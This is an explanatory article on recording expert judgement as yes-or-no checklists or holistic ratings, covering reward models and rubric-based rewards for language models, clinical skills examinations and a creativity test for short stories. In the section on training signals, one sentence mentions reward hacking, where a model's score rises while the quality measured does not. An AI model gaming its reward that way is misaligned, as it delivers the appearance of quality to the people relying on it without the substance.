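# Binary checklists and holistic ratings in the annotation of expert judgement

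## Two ways to record an expert's judgement

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay poets, physicians and other specialists to judge the models' text. They use some of these judgements only to measure how good a model is, and others to train it. In training, the form of the expert's answer affects what the model learns.

Annotators, the people who judge the work, can record their judgement in two main ways. A binary checklist is a list of requirements, or criteria, that the annotator marks yes or no. A holistic judgement is a single verdict on the whole work, which may be a score (a holistic rating) or a choice between two works. Rubric is the broader term for any set of criteria, often weighted, for judging a kind of work or a particular task, so a binary checklist is a rubric that allows only yes or no answers.

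The choice is older than language models. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, traces rubrics to educational assessment, where examiners wanted to rely less on overall impressions. One reason was the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the marks for every separate quality.

An invented example shows where the two forms part ways. A client asks for a short poem, and a developer turns the brief into five yes-or-no criteria:

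1. The poem has at most twelve lines.
2. It takes place in a railway station at night.
3. Somebody in it is waiting.
4. The last line is a question.
5. The poem never names an emotion outright.

Two poems pass all five criteria, so they tie on the checklist. A poetry editor rates the first 4 out of 10 and the second 8. The first goes through platform, clock and suitcase in the order anyone would expect. In the second, the station clock has stopped, and the woman on the bench sets her watch by it. The editor gives a third poem 9, but it ranks last on the checklist because it is fourteen lines long and passes only four criteria. That ranking may be right if the client needs the poem to fit on a card.

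### What checklists offer and what they may miss

Checklists are appealing partly because annotators tend to agree on them. Two annotators who count a poem's lines will nearly always reach the same number, whereas two editors who rate the poem may well differ over a 4 or a 6. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* lists better agreement between raters and more precise feedback as advantages of scoring qualities separately. A poet who gets 4 out of 10 learns little about what to change, but she learns from a "no" on the first criterion that she needs to cut two lines. Anyone who audits the verdict later can also check the disputed item directly.

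Checklists are also cheap to automate with a language-model judge, a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare responses in place of a person. In the usual set-ups, which Wolfe describes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, the judge picks the better of two responses or scores a single response (from 1 to 5, say), sometimes with a reference answer. Such judges can be biased towards the response that comes first, the longer response, or text that they generated themselves, and Wolfe argues that detailed criteria make them more reliable. To study how the wording of rubrics affects such judges, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, collected 129,770 judgements from five models in about a day for US$236.69, roughly a fifth of a cent each.

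Overall preferences also have drawbacks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on them tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and that training this way requires many comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which supplies training data.

Critics reply that checklists miss originality and craft. Edwin Chen, founder and chief executive of the data company Surge AI, gave the example of an eight-line poem about the moon in the Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025). In his example, a developer who does not think hard about quality checks whether the text is a poem, has eight lines and contains the word "moon". Chen wants to know whether it is unique, has subtle imagery and surprises the reader. He has a commercial interest in this view, because Surge sells the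 judgement of skilled people and, by his account, took in over a billion dollars in a year with fewer than 100 employees. However, Surge also sells rubrics and automatic verifiers, so its commercial interest is not limited to holistic judgement.

Chen's own questions about surprise and imagery are yes-or-no questions, so an expert could answer them on a checklist, and that checklist might well separate the two station poems. The problem with the moon checklist is its choice of criteria, all of which someone with no ear for verse could judge. The moon example leaves open whether anyone can write good criteria for originality, since experts may use some knowledge they can't state, and whether yes-or-no answers are too coarse for such criteria.

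### Four things that a comparison can change

Studies that compare checklists with ratings often change the unit, the scale, the judge and the aggregation at the same time. Any of these changes could produce the reported difference.

The unit is the thing that receives a verdict, either one item or the whole work. The scale is the set of permitted answers. It is natural to associate yes-or-no answers with items and grades with wholes, but all four combinations are possible:

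| | Yes or no | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| One item | Is the last line a question? | How vivid is the station, from 0 to 4? |
| Whole poem | Would you publish this poem? | How good is this poem, from 1 to 10? |

The upper right cell holds attribute ratings, each a grade for one named quality. The lower left cell is common in mathematics, where developers train models on whether the final answer matches the known solution. Gunjal and colleagues treat that check as a rubric with a single criterion. They used their scoring formula with yes-or-no items but note that it could also take graded ones. A choice between two poems also belongs near the lower left, because it has two possible answers and concerns whole works.

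The standard vocabulary makes it easy to confuse unit and scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the work. Holistic rubrics yield one overall judgement, analytic rubrics give a separate score for each dimension, and atomic rubrics consist of minimal propositions, where the judge decides whether each one holds rather than to what degree. The units get smaller at each step, and at the last step the scale also gets coarser. If a study finds that atomic rubrics are better than holistic ones, that result alone doesn't show whether the smaller units or the simpler answers helped.

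A yes-or-no scale also loses less information when several people use it. In Surge AI's *The pitfalls of inter-rater reliability in data labeling and machine learning*, three of five annotators marked one tweet as not funny, and all five marked another as not funny. A majority vote gives both tweets the same label, but the share of "funny" votes preserves the difference, with two in five for the first tweet and none for the second.

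The judge may be an expert, a lay reader or a language model, and the effect of changing the judge can be mistaken for an effect of using a checklist. Surge AI reports that the automated grader of EQ-Bench, a public leaderboard for creative writing, agreed with expert writers as little as 43 per cent of the time. In one case the grader preferred a story with so many metaphors that a professional writer called it close to parody. If Surge's figures hold, they count against that grader. The grader was a language model that marked how strongly it preferred one text on each of several qualities, while the human experts compared whole texts and also scored qualities. Neither used a binary checklist, so the result cannot show that yes-or-no criteria fail.

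Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, took more care to vary one thing at a time. They compared people with language models on the same rubric, and then different rubrics with the same kind of judge. One of their datasets, InfoBench, allows an unusually clean comparison because three experts judged five model outputs for each of 50 instructions, giving every output both an overall score from 1 to 5 and yes-or-no answers to a list of items. The judges and texts are the same for both methods, but the unit being judged and the scale still change together. Their essay data are harder to compare, because the raters who gave overall scores were told to ignore "conventions" of writing, while a separate set of item scores included them.

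Aggregation is the rule that combines item verdicts into one result. For InfoBench, Huynh and colleagues ranked outputs by the share of instructions followed. For essays they used a much stricter rule, under which one essay beats another only if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. They report that such conservative rules tended to lower agreement between people and language models, so a poor result for a set of criteria may come from the aggregation rule rather than the criteria. A developer can also let one failure, such as unsafe advice, override all the other verdicts, or give credit only when every answer is yes, in which case the fourteen-line poem would get no credit. Another option is to show the judge all the criteria and ask for one overall score, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation.

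### From a verdict to a training signal

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better poems. With holistic judgements, the developer usually starts by collecting many preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The editor who gave the station poems 4 and 8 would label the second as better.

Next the developer trains a reward model, a model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Nobody tells it what the number should be for any given poem. It has only the labels, and the Bradley-Terry model links the two. If the reward model gives poem A the score a and poem B the score b, then the predicted probability that an expert prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

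P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If two poems have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises a poem's probability to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the experts' labels more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the expert's choice. If the preferred poem leads by 1, the penalty is about 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the penalty is about 1.31. Adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities or the penalties, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

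In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes new poems, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model being trained so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. It carries a risk of reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

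The label omits much of the editor's judgement. It is the same whether she gave the poems 4 and 8 or 7 and 8, and it does not include her reasons. Wolfe considers the lack of reasons a main weakness of the method, because the developer can no longer control which qualities the reward favours, or by how much.

A checklist can supply the reward more directly. In explicit aggregation a judge answers each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

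reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each c is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each w is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight lets the developer compare rewards across prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. They set the weight at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. They gave pitfalls a weight of 0.9 and worded them positively, so that "yes" means the response avoided the error.

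The same weights can be applied to the station poems. The night-time setting and the waiting figure are essential (1.0 each), the length is important (0.7), the closing question is optional (0.3), and the rule against naming an emotion is a pitfall (0.9). The weights add up to 3.9. The fourteen-line poem fails only on length, so its reward is 3.2 / 3.9, or about 0.82. The other two poems meet every criterion, so each gets 3.9 / 3.9, or 1. Changing the weights cannot separate these two, because the top and bottom of the fraction are equal whenever every answer is yes.

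The reward doesn't train the model to prefer the poem the editor rated 8 to the one she rated 4, and it pushes the model away from the one she rated 9. To break the tie between the first two, the developer needs another criterion on which they differ, an item scored on a scale, or a judgement of each poem as a whole.

### Agreement and validity

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different judges give the same work the same verdict. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. People who compare checklists with ratings often report agreement because they can measure it without an outside standard, and readers can easily mistake it for validity.

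Even agreement is hard to measure on checklists. Suppose two annotators apply one criterion to 100 poems. Both say yes to 90, and each alone says yes to five of the other ten, so they agree on 90 per cent of the poems. But each says yes 95 times in 100, and two people who did that at random would agree on 90.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.89 for the same answers. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), a study of a reporting checklist for medical papers, used AC1 for this reason. Whether checklists appear to produce more or less agreement than ratings can therefore depend on the statistic, especially when nearly every answer is yes.

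High agreement can also go with low validity. A developer might use the question "Does the poem contain a simile?" to pick out good poems. If two annotators apply it to ten poems and find a simile in the same five, they agree perfectly. But if an editor thinks five of the ten are good, and only two of those contain a simile, the checklist's answers match the editor's judgement on four poems, fewer than the five expected from coin tosses.

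Surge AI's article on inter-rater reliability includes a logic puzzle that 80 per cent of respondents reportedly answer in the same wrong way. A platform that rewards consensus would therefore penalise the people who answered correctly.

Han and Kim tested whether increasing agreement among language-model judges also increases their agreement with humans. They found the parts of each rubric on which five judges disagreed most, had one of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts, and measured the effect against human verdicts that the procedure had not used. On SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the experts showed no detectable change (estimate −0.007, 95 per cent interval −0.037 to 0.021).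 The other two datasets did not show an increase in agreement among the judges as large as SummEval's. Because the SummEval scores were graded, the study bears on agreement in general and not on yes-or-no items in particular.

Low agreement is harder to interpret. Chen argues on Gradient Dissent's *The Startup Powering The Data Behind AGI* (2025) that agreement between annotators is a flawed measure for work such as poetry, and two good editors can indeed differ without either being careless. But their disagreement also limits how closely any score can match expert judgement. If a second editor gave the station poems 8 and 4 where the first gave 4 and 8, no checklist or rating could match both, and a developer testing validity would first have to decide whose judgement to use as the standard.

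## Clinical skills examinations: checklists and global ratings compared

Medical schools can partly avoid choosing whose judgement to use as the standard, because they know each candidate's level of training before any examiner marks them. If consultants score no better than students on a clinical task, the scoring method probably misses some of the consultants' skill. Seniority is an imperfect measure of skill, but it doesn't depend on either the checklist or the overall rating.

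The usual test of clinical skills is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which dates from the 1970s. Candidates move through timed stations, each with one task, such as taking a patient's history or suturing skin. At many stations they meet a standardised patient, a person trained to present the same case in the same way to every candidate. An examiner fills in a checklist for the task and often adds a global rating, the medical term for a holistic rating. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, studied examinations at a Saudi medical college where students had six minutes at each of ten stations. Examiners filled in the checklist during the performance and gave a global rating from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent) at the end.

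Researchers use "global rating" loosely. Khan and Khan's examiners gave one grade for the whole performance. *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) used scales with six to eight separate qualities, each graded from 1 to 5. Because these scores are sums of attribute ratings, comparing them with a yes-or-no checklist mainly tests the scale and the choice of items, not whether examiners should judge the performance as a whole.

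### The founding comparisons

Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) scored 39 students with detailed checklists and another 57 with a single global rating per station, using the same stations for both groups. The two formats were equally reliable between raters and between stations, and their scores correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test.

Surgeons then found signs that global ratings were better. In *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, Martin, Regehr and colleagues (1997) tested 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) on live and bench-model versions of the same examination. Global ratings separated the residents by level of training in both versions, but checklists did not. With so few residents, though, the checklists could easily have missed a real difference.

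Regehr and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*, tested 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training. The residents performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations, and two qualified surgeons marked each station. One completed a checklist and then a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating. Comparing the two global ratings shows whether completing a checklist first improves the global rating.

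To measure reliability between stations, Regehr and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the candidates who do well at one station also do well at the others. If k stations have an average correlation of r with one another, and their scores vary by similar amounts, then

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the global ratings alone. By the formula, an alpha of 0.79 over eight stations corresponds to an average correlation between stations of about 0.32, and 0.85 corresponds to about 0.41. An examination marked only by checklist would need about 12 such stations to reach the same alpha as eight stations marked only by global ratings.

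Regehr and colleagues also used the scores to predict the residents' level of training. Checklist scores accounted for 58 per cent of the variation, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised the share to 71 per cent. The pattern was much the same in predicting independent evaluations of the operative results. Global ratings were about as good with a checklist as without one. Checklists were still useful, since 58 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 with level of training.

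*OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999) compared clinical clerks (medical students on placement), family practice residents and experienced family physicians. According to *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023), the experienced physicians scored significantly lower than both other groups on checklists and significantly higher on broader ratings. If that result were typical, a checklist could rank the best candidates last.

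It does not seem to be typical. In a systematic review with searches up to February 2013, the reviewers found 45 studies that had used both formats to assess health professionals in simulations. They pooled the reliability estimates:

| Reliability | Checklist | Global scale |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

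Different raters agreed about equally well on either format. Global scales gave more consistent results from one station to the next, although the 95 per cent intervals overlap (0.56 to 0.77 for checklists, 0.73 to 0.85 for global scales). The figure for consistency between checklist items comes from only four studies and is very uncertain. Checklists and global scales usually had similar evidence of validity, such as how scores related to training, and the reviewers judged checklists more favourably than earlier work had. They also noted that each task needs its own checklist, whereas one global scale can serve many tasks.

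### How closely the two scores agree

Across 16 of the studies in that review, checklist and global scores had a pooled correlation of 0.76. Examination boards often take a high correlation as a sign that a station works well. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, by Pell, Homer and Fuller, examined what a gap between the two scores might indicate about an assessment. But a high correlation doesn't show which format is better, and it may be inflated because the same examiner usually fills in both forms within minutes.

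Two Saudi studies illustrate the limits of such correlations. Khan and Khan compared checklist scores and global ratings for 93 fourth-year students at 20 stations. At each station, the two formats shared between 35 and 87 per cent of their variation, equivalent to correlations of about 0.59 to 0.93. The lowest figure came from a physical examination station where the average score was 98 per cent, which left too little variation in the scores for a strong correlation.

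Mahmoud found a correlation of 0.86 between checklist totals and global ratings among 71 final-year students. His examiners rated four broad domains, including empathy, before adding up the checklist, so that the total would be less likely to sway them. Reliability across stations was also similar for the two formats. Each of the two Saudi studies tested students at a single level of training, so neither could show which format better tracks growing expertise.

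Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, found a much weaker correlation between checklist and global scores among 144 Dutch residents at the end of a two-week course. Each resident treated one simulated patient for 15 minutes while one examiner completed three forms. On the checklist, the examiner marked critical decisions, such as recognising an obstructed airway, yes or no for "correct" and "timely". The competency scale had nine items graded from 1 to 7, and the global scale was a single grade out of 10. The global grade correlated 0.85 with the competency scale but only 0.19 with the checklist.

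Part of that gap comes from pooling four different scenarios. Checklist scores averaged 92, 93 and 96 per cent in three of them and 40 per cent in the fourth, which involved severe bleeding after an injury, while global grades did not differ significantly between scenarios. The published means and standard deviations imply that differences between scenarios account for about 63 per cent of the variation in checklist scores. Within a scenario, they imply a correlation of about 0.37 between checklist score and global grade. That is still low, but three of the checklists were so easy that they could hardly separate good residents from adequate ones.

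Dankbaar and colleagues also had eight examiners rescore videos of 22 residents. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when examiners give identical scores and near 0 when almost none of the variation in scores reflects differences between candidates. It was 0.30 for "correct" and 0.39 for "timely" on the checklist, and 0.50 for the global grade. Examiners from different specialities disagreed about whether the checklist items were relevant.

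Agreement on the six clinical items of the competency scale was 0.49, almost the same as for the global grade, so dividing the performance into parts did not alone reduce agreement. The yes-or-no answers may have reduced it, but so may the content of the items, since the checklist named particular decisions and the graded items described general skills. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that more global scales should replace checklists in general, which is a lot to infer from one course.

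### Do experts lose marks by skipping steps?

The usual explanation for poor checklist results is that checklists reward thoroughness over expertise. According to Mahmoud, novices collect large amounts of information hoping to reach a diagnosis, whereas experts respond to what they notice and skip the less relevant steps. Suppose a checklist for a persistent cough contains 20 questions, and a student asks 17 of them. A family physician learns early that the cough began soon after the patient started a new blood-pressure drug, and she stops after eight questions. She may have the better diagnosis, but she scores 8 and the student scores 17.

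The fall in experienced physicians' scores in 1999 fits this explanation. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues later filmed 14 clerks, 14 residents and 14 family physicians in two 15-minute interviews with standardised patients to find out how experts' interviewing differs (*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, 2002).

If the explanation is right, experts should lose marks mainly on tasks that let them skip steps. Scrubbing for surgery gives them little room to do so, since even an expert has to scrub every finger. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* used a 22-item checklist and found that scores differed between three levels of surgical experience, with the clearest difference between novices and the rest. Raters agreed almost perfectly (intraclass correlation 0.99).

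Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in a Danish study of heart ultrasound titled *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, asked 15 interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants to scan the same healthy man. An expert who did not know who had made each scan graded it overall from 1 to 5, and later used a checklist to grade the separate features of every recommended image, also on a five-point scale. The correlation with seniority was 0.76 for the overall grade and 0.74 for the checklist total.

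The consultants took a median of 17 minutes, compared with 35 for the interns, and generally did not lose marks by working faster. Nielsen and colleagues had told everyone to record all the recommended images, which left little opportunity to skip any. Even so, the lowest checklist total among the consultants was 109 out of 440, just below the interns' median of 110, although no consultant received an overall grade below 3. That consultant may have left out several images, since a missing image scored zero, but Nielsen and colleagues do not explain the low total.

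Both of Nielsen and colleagues' forms used graded scales, so the study mostly isolates the effect of judging parts rather than the whole. That effect on validity was small. The two forms also showed similar reliability once they were scored on the same scale. When a second expert regraded ten scans, the intraclass correlation was 0.95 for the checklist total, which ran from 0 to 440, and 0.61 for the overall grade, which ran from 1 to 5. Small disagreements matter less on the longer scale, and when the checklist was converted to the shorter one, its correlation fell to 0.66. With only ten scans, the difference between 0.66 and 0.61 means little.

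Evidence from residents also counts against the idea that checklists generally fail. At 27 stations, examiners used both formats to score internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Both scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and at only one station the ratings rose while the checklist scores did not. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* also found a small but significant rise with training in both formats in simulated children's emergencies. But the doctors who lost marks in 1999 were experienced physicians. Checklist scores might rise through residency and fall only later, once doctors have learned what they can safely leave out.

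Dankbaar and colleagues also offer the thoroughness explanation, but it fits their data poorly. Their residents averaged less than six months' experience with acute patients, so few could have been skipping steps because they were experts. Easy checklists and disagreement over which items mattered are more likely causes.

Checklists can also fail to reward expertise, even when they don't penalise it. Read and colleagues describe two students who get a yes on every item, one quickly and the other only after repeated attempts. The students get the same score, as the two station poems do, but adding an item for speed would separate them.

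To test whether the choice of items matters, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, compared checklists meant to cover everything with checklists of items that help a doctor choose between competing diagnoses. Earlier research on physical examinations had found that scores from the second kind generalised better. In the cough example, the second kind would keep the question about new drugs and drop many of the others, so the physician would lose fewer marks.

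Candidates also adapt to the scoring form they expect. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on the broader ratings, while those who expected ratings did the reverse. Students expecting a checklist asked many closed questions to gather information, while those expecting ratings asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient. A checklist can therefore encourage thoroughness as well as reward it, a risk that also arises when developers train models on rubrics.

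### Trained examiners and enough stations

Regehr and colleagues recommended global ratings, provided that experts give them. Read and colleagues tested part of that condition with six examiners from Calgary, who had one to six years' experience marking such examinations, and six from Edinburgh, who had none. All the examiners watched videos of the same 12 veterinary students at four stations.

Reliability for experienced examiners was 0.76 with checklists and 0.86 with global scales, compared with 0.42 and 0.70 for new examiners. Inexperience lowered both figures, but it lowered the checklist figure more, even though checklists supposedly need less expertise. However, the examiners always completed the checklist first, which may have made their global ratings more consistent. The new examiners worked at a veterinary school, so the result cannot be extended to lay people.

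Global ratings also depended more than checklist scores on how strict the examiner was. Among the experienced examiners, differences in strictness accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in global scores and 4 per cent of that in checklist scores. Strictness hardly matters if the same examiners rank every candidate, but it can decide who passes when different examiners apply a fixed pass mark. Training may reduce such differences. Dankbaar and colleagues suspect that a lack of training in assessing communication explains why their examiners agreed so little on it (intraclass correlation 0.27).

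Read and colleagues also estimated how many stations an examination would need to reach a reliability of 0.7 with one examiner per station. With global scales, experienced examiners would need five stations and new examiners about 12. With checklists, either group would need more than 12.

Extra examiners cannot replace extra stations. Dankbaar and colleagues estimated that a reliability of 0.8 for a single scenario would take four examiners per candidate with the global grade and 5 to 13 with the checklist. They note that the correlation between a candidate's scores on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1 to 0.3, so examiners who agree on how well a doctor handled one patient may still learn little about how she would treat the next. By the formula for alpha, eight stations with an average correlation of 0.3 give a reliability of 0.77, and eight with 0.1 give only 0.47.

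## Fourteen yes-or-no tests of creativity in short stories

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) presents the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which asks 14 yes-or-no questions about a short story. The score is the number of yeses. Fiction is a hard subject for a checklist because nobody can observe a story's originality as directly as a clinical examiner can see whether a candidate asked about new drugs or scrubbed every finger.

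The name comes from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (1966), in which people suggest unusual uses for objects, for example, or respond to impossible situations. The scoring covers fluency (how many meaningful ideas a person has), flexibility (how varied they are), originality (how unusual they are) and elaboration (how detailed they are). These tests measure creativity as a process, but Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to judge a finished product, partly because nobody can observe a language model's creative process in an interpretable form.

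### From 126 suggestions to 14 questions

They began with eight people who teach, study or practise creative writing, including two professors, a novelist and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to propose up to five measures for each dimension, and afterwards read a very short story from *The New Yorker* and revised the list. The group produced 126 measures. Three of the researchers sorted these into 14 sets, five for fluency and three for each of the other dimensions, and kept the most fully worded measure from each set. If a measure wasn't already a question, GPT-4 turned it into one. For example, one expert's remark that an original piece isn't clichéd became "Is the story an original piece of writing without any cliches?"

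Each question counts for one point, although some had much more support than others. Six of the eight experts proposed something about character development, but the questions on endings and on emotional flexibility both came from a single lecturer.

The dimensions also changed meaning when they were adapted for stories. The original tests measure fluency by counting ideas, but the five fluency questions for stories cover pacing, the balance of scene and summary, literary devices, the ending and coherence.

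Chakrabarty and colleagues based their choice of a yes-or-no scale on a 1971 study by Matell and Jacoby, which found that the reliability and validity of rating items did not depend on the number of points on the scale. If that holds for fiction, a two-point scale is no worse than a seven-point one, but the finding gives no reason to prefer it. The researchers also asked for a written reason of at least one to three sentences with every answer. They could compare stories by counting the answers and use the reasons to find out why a story had failed.

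### How experts marked 48 stories

The experiment used 12 *New Yorker* stories, by authors including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised each plot in one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from each summary. The models tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand their drafts to within 200 words of the original's length.

Ten new experts, including professors, literary agents and trained writers, marked the stories. Three of them read each set of four stories without the authors' names. They answered the 14 questions for each story, ranked the four by preference and guessed whether an experienced writer, an amateur or an AI had written each one. Altogether, the experts gave 2,016 yes-or-no answers. The table shows the percentage of yes answers for each source and the agreement between experts. Agreement is measured by Fleiss's kappa,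 which, unlike Cohen's, allows more than two judges.

| Dimension | Question about | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Coherence | 91.7 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 0.27 |
| | Pacing | 94.4 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| | Scene and summary | 91.7 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 8.3 | 0.27 |
| | Literary devices | 88.9 | 13.9 | 36.1 | 5.6 | 0.37 |
| | Ending | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 0.48 |
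| Flexibility | Emotional flexibility | 91.7 | 36.1 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 0.32 |
| | Perspective and voice | 72.2 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0.44 |
| | Surprising but fitting turns | 88.9 | 30.6 | 19.4 | 11.1 | 0.39 |
| Originality | Form | 63.9 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| | Thought (no clichés) | 91.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| | Theme and content | 75.0 | 11.1 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 0.66 |
| Elaboration | Setting | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 0.33 |
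| | Character development | 61.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| | Subtext | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| Average | | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 | 0.41 |

The magazine's stories passed 11.9 of the 14 tests on average, and experts ranked them first 89 per cent of the time. Stories by Claude 1.3, the best of the three models, passed an average of 4.2.

These pass rates are out of date, because all three models date from 2023 or earlier. Even for those models, the choice of human stories may have widened the gap. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that the human stories were highly literary, with no casual or middling writing among them. The experts also attributed more than 80 per cent of the GPT stories to an AI. They could revise their answers at any time, so those who suspected that a story was by an AI may have marked it more harshly.

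Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, tested 17 later models on eight creative tasks, including writing *New Yorker*-style stories. They did much of the scoring with language-model judges that they had checked against people. In creative writing and logical reasoning, the largest models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families scored about 0.10 higher than smaller open models on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure combines several tasks and measures, so it can't be compared with the 2023 pass rates to see how far models have improved. Other researchers have since had experts choose directly between human and model fiction.

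### How far the experts agreed

The experts agreed moderately on single questions, with an average kappa of 0.41. Their totals out of 14 correlated at 0.69, which Chakrabarty and colleagues took as confirming the test's validity. But the correlation is evidence of agreement, and some increase is expected when 14 noisy answers are added up, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The gap between the magazine's stories and the models' stories also inflates both figures. Suppose the experts could tell the four sources apart but had no shared view about which of two GPT-4 stories, or two *New Yorker* stories, was better. Each expert would then say yes with a probability equal to the source's pass rate. If m is the average of the four pass rates on a question and s is the average of their squares, the expected kappa is

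kappa = (s − m²) / (m × (1 − m))

For the subtext question, m is 0.271 and s is 0.202, which gives a kappa of about 0.65, compared with the experts' actual 0.66. Over all 14 questions, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.40, compared with the 0.41 that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Differences between sources could also explain the correlation between totals. They alone would produce a correlation of 0.69 if the totals for stories from one source had a standard deviation of about 2.7.

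The experts may still have agreed about individual stories. They probably did on originality of theme, where their agreement was 0.66 and the calculation gives 0.43. On the question about clichés, their agreement was only 0.40, below the calculated 0.47. Agreement about texts from the same source matters most for training, because the developer usually has to choose between several texts by the same model.

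### What a yes to "is this original?" records

To answer the yes-or-no question about clichés, an expert has to compare the whole story with others she has read and decide whether it is original enough, whereas she could answer "Is the last line a question?" by checking one line. Her yes means that her overall impression was above some threshold, but the data contain neither the impression nor the threshold. Two experts who find a story equally fresh may give different answers because one is stricter, and experts may also agree on a yes when one thinks the story competent and the other thinks it brilliant.

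The question also combines two requirements. One expert wrote that a Claude story avoided overused expressions but had hackneyed ideas and themes. If the question is read literally, the answer should be no if a story contains even one cliché. The *New Yorker* stories passed this test 92 per cent of the time, so the experts probably weighed any clichés against the rest of the story, as they would have for a rating.

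Most of the other questions need the same kind of judgement. An ending must feel "natural and earned", and the parts of the story must form a "satisfying whole". One of the ten experts remarked that words such as "satisfying" and "sophisticated" are tricky in assessing art. The answers are still subjective, though the checklist may well help by narrowing the expert's attention to one quality at a time. One literary agent said that the checklist let him express subjective feelings in a thorough and structured way.

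Other questions are easier to answer but penalise legitimate choices. A fine story told in the ordinary way gets a no on "Does the story show originality in its form?", and even the *New Yorker* stories passed that question only 64 per cent of the time. A professor on the panel said that excellent stories often failed the questions about form and multiple points of view. Experienced physicians lost marks in a similar way, for not asking questions they had good reason to skip. Grading form from 1 to 10 would not solve this, since the story would still get a low grade for something it never attempted.

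Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that their experts came from "highbrow" literary fiction and that the test may favour Western conventions. They did not measure how much the questions overlap. One expert found it hard to discuss pacing without discussing scene and summary, so a story with good pacing may earn two points for much the same strength. Two experts thought the list lacked a question about voice, which one of them considered crucial to good literary writing.

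### Experts without criteria

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a very different procedure, the Consensual Assessment Technique. Its principle is that the best available measure of a work's creativity is the collective judgement of experts in its field. The experts rate whole works independently, without any supplied criteria or definition of creativity.

*Towards a Theory of Affect and Software Developers' Performance* (2016) shows the technique in use. Participants wrote captions for six pictures. Five professors of design and arts, the humanities or creative writing then rated each caption on the statement "This caption is creative", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), using their own definitions of creativity. The professors did not know the purpose of the experiment or that there were other judges.

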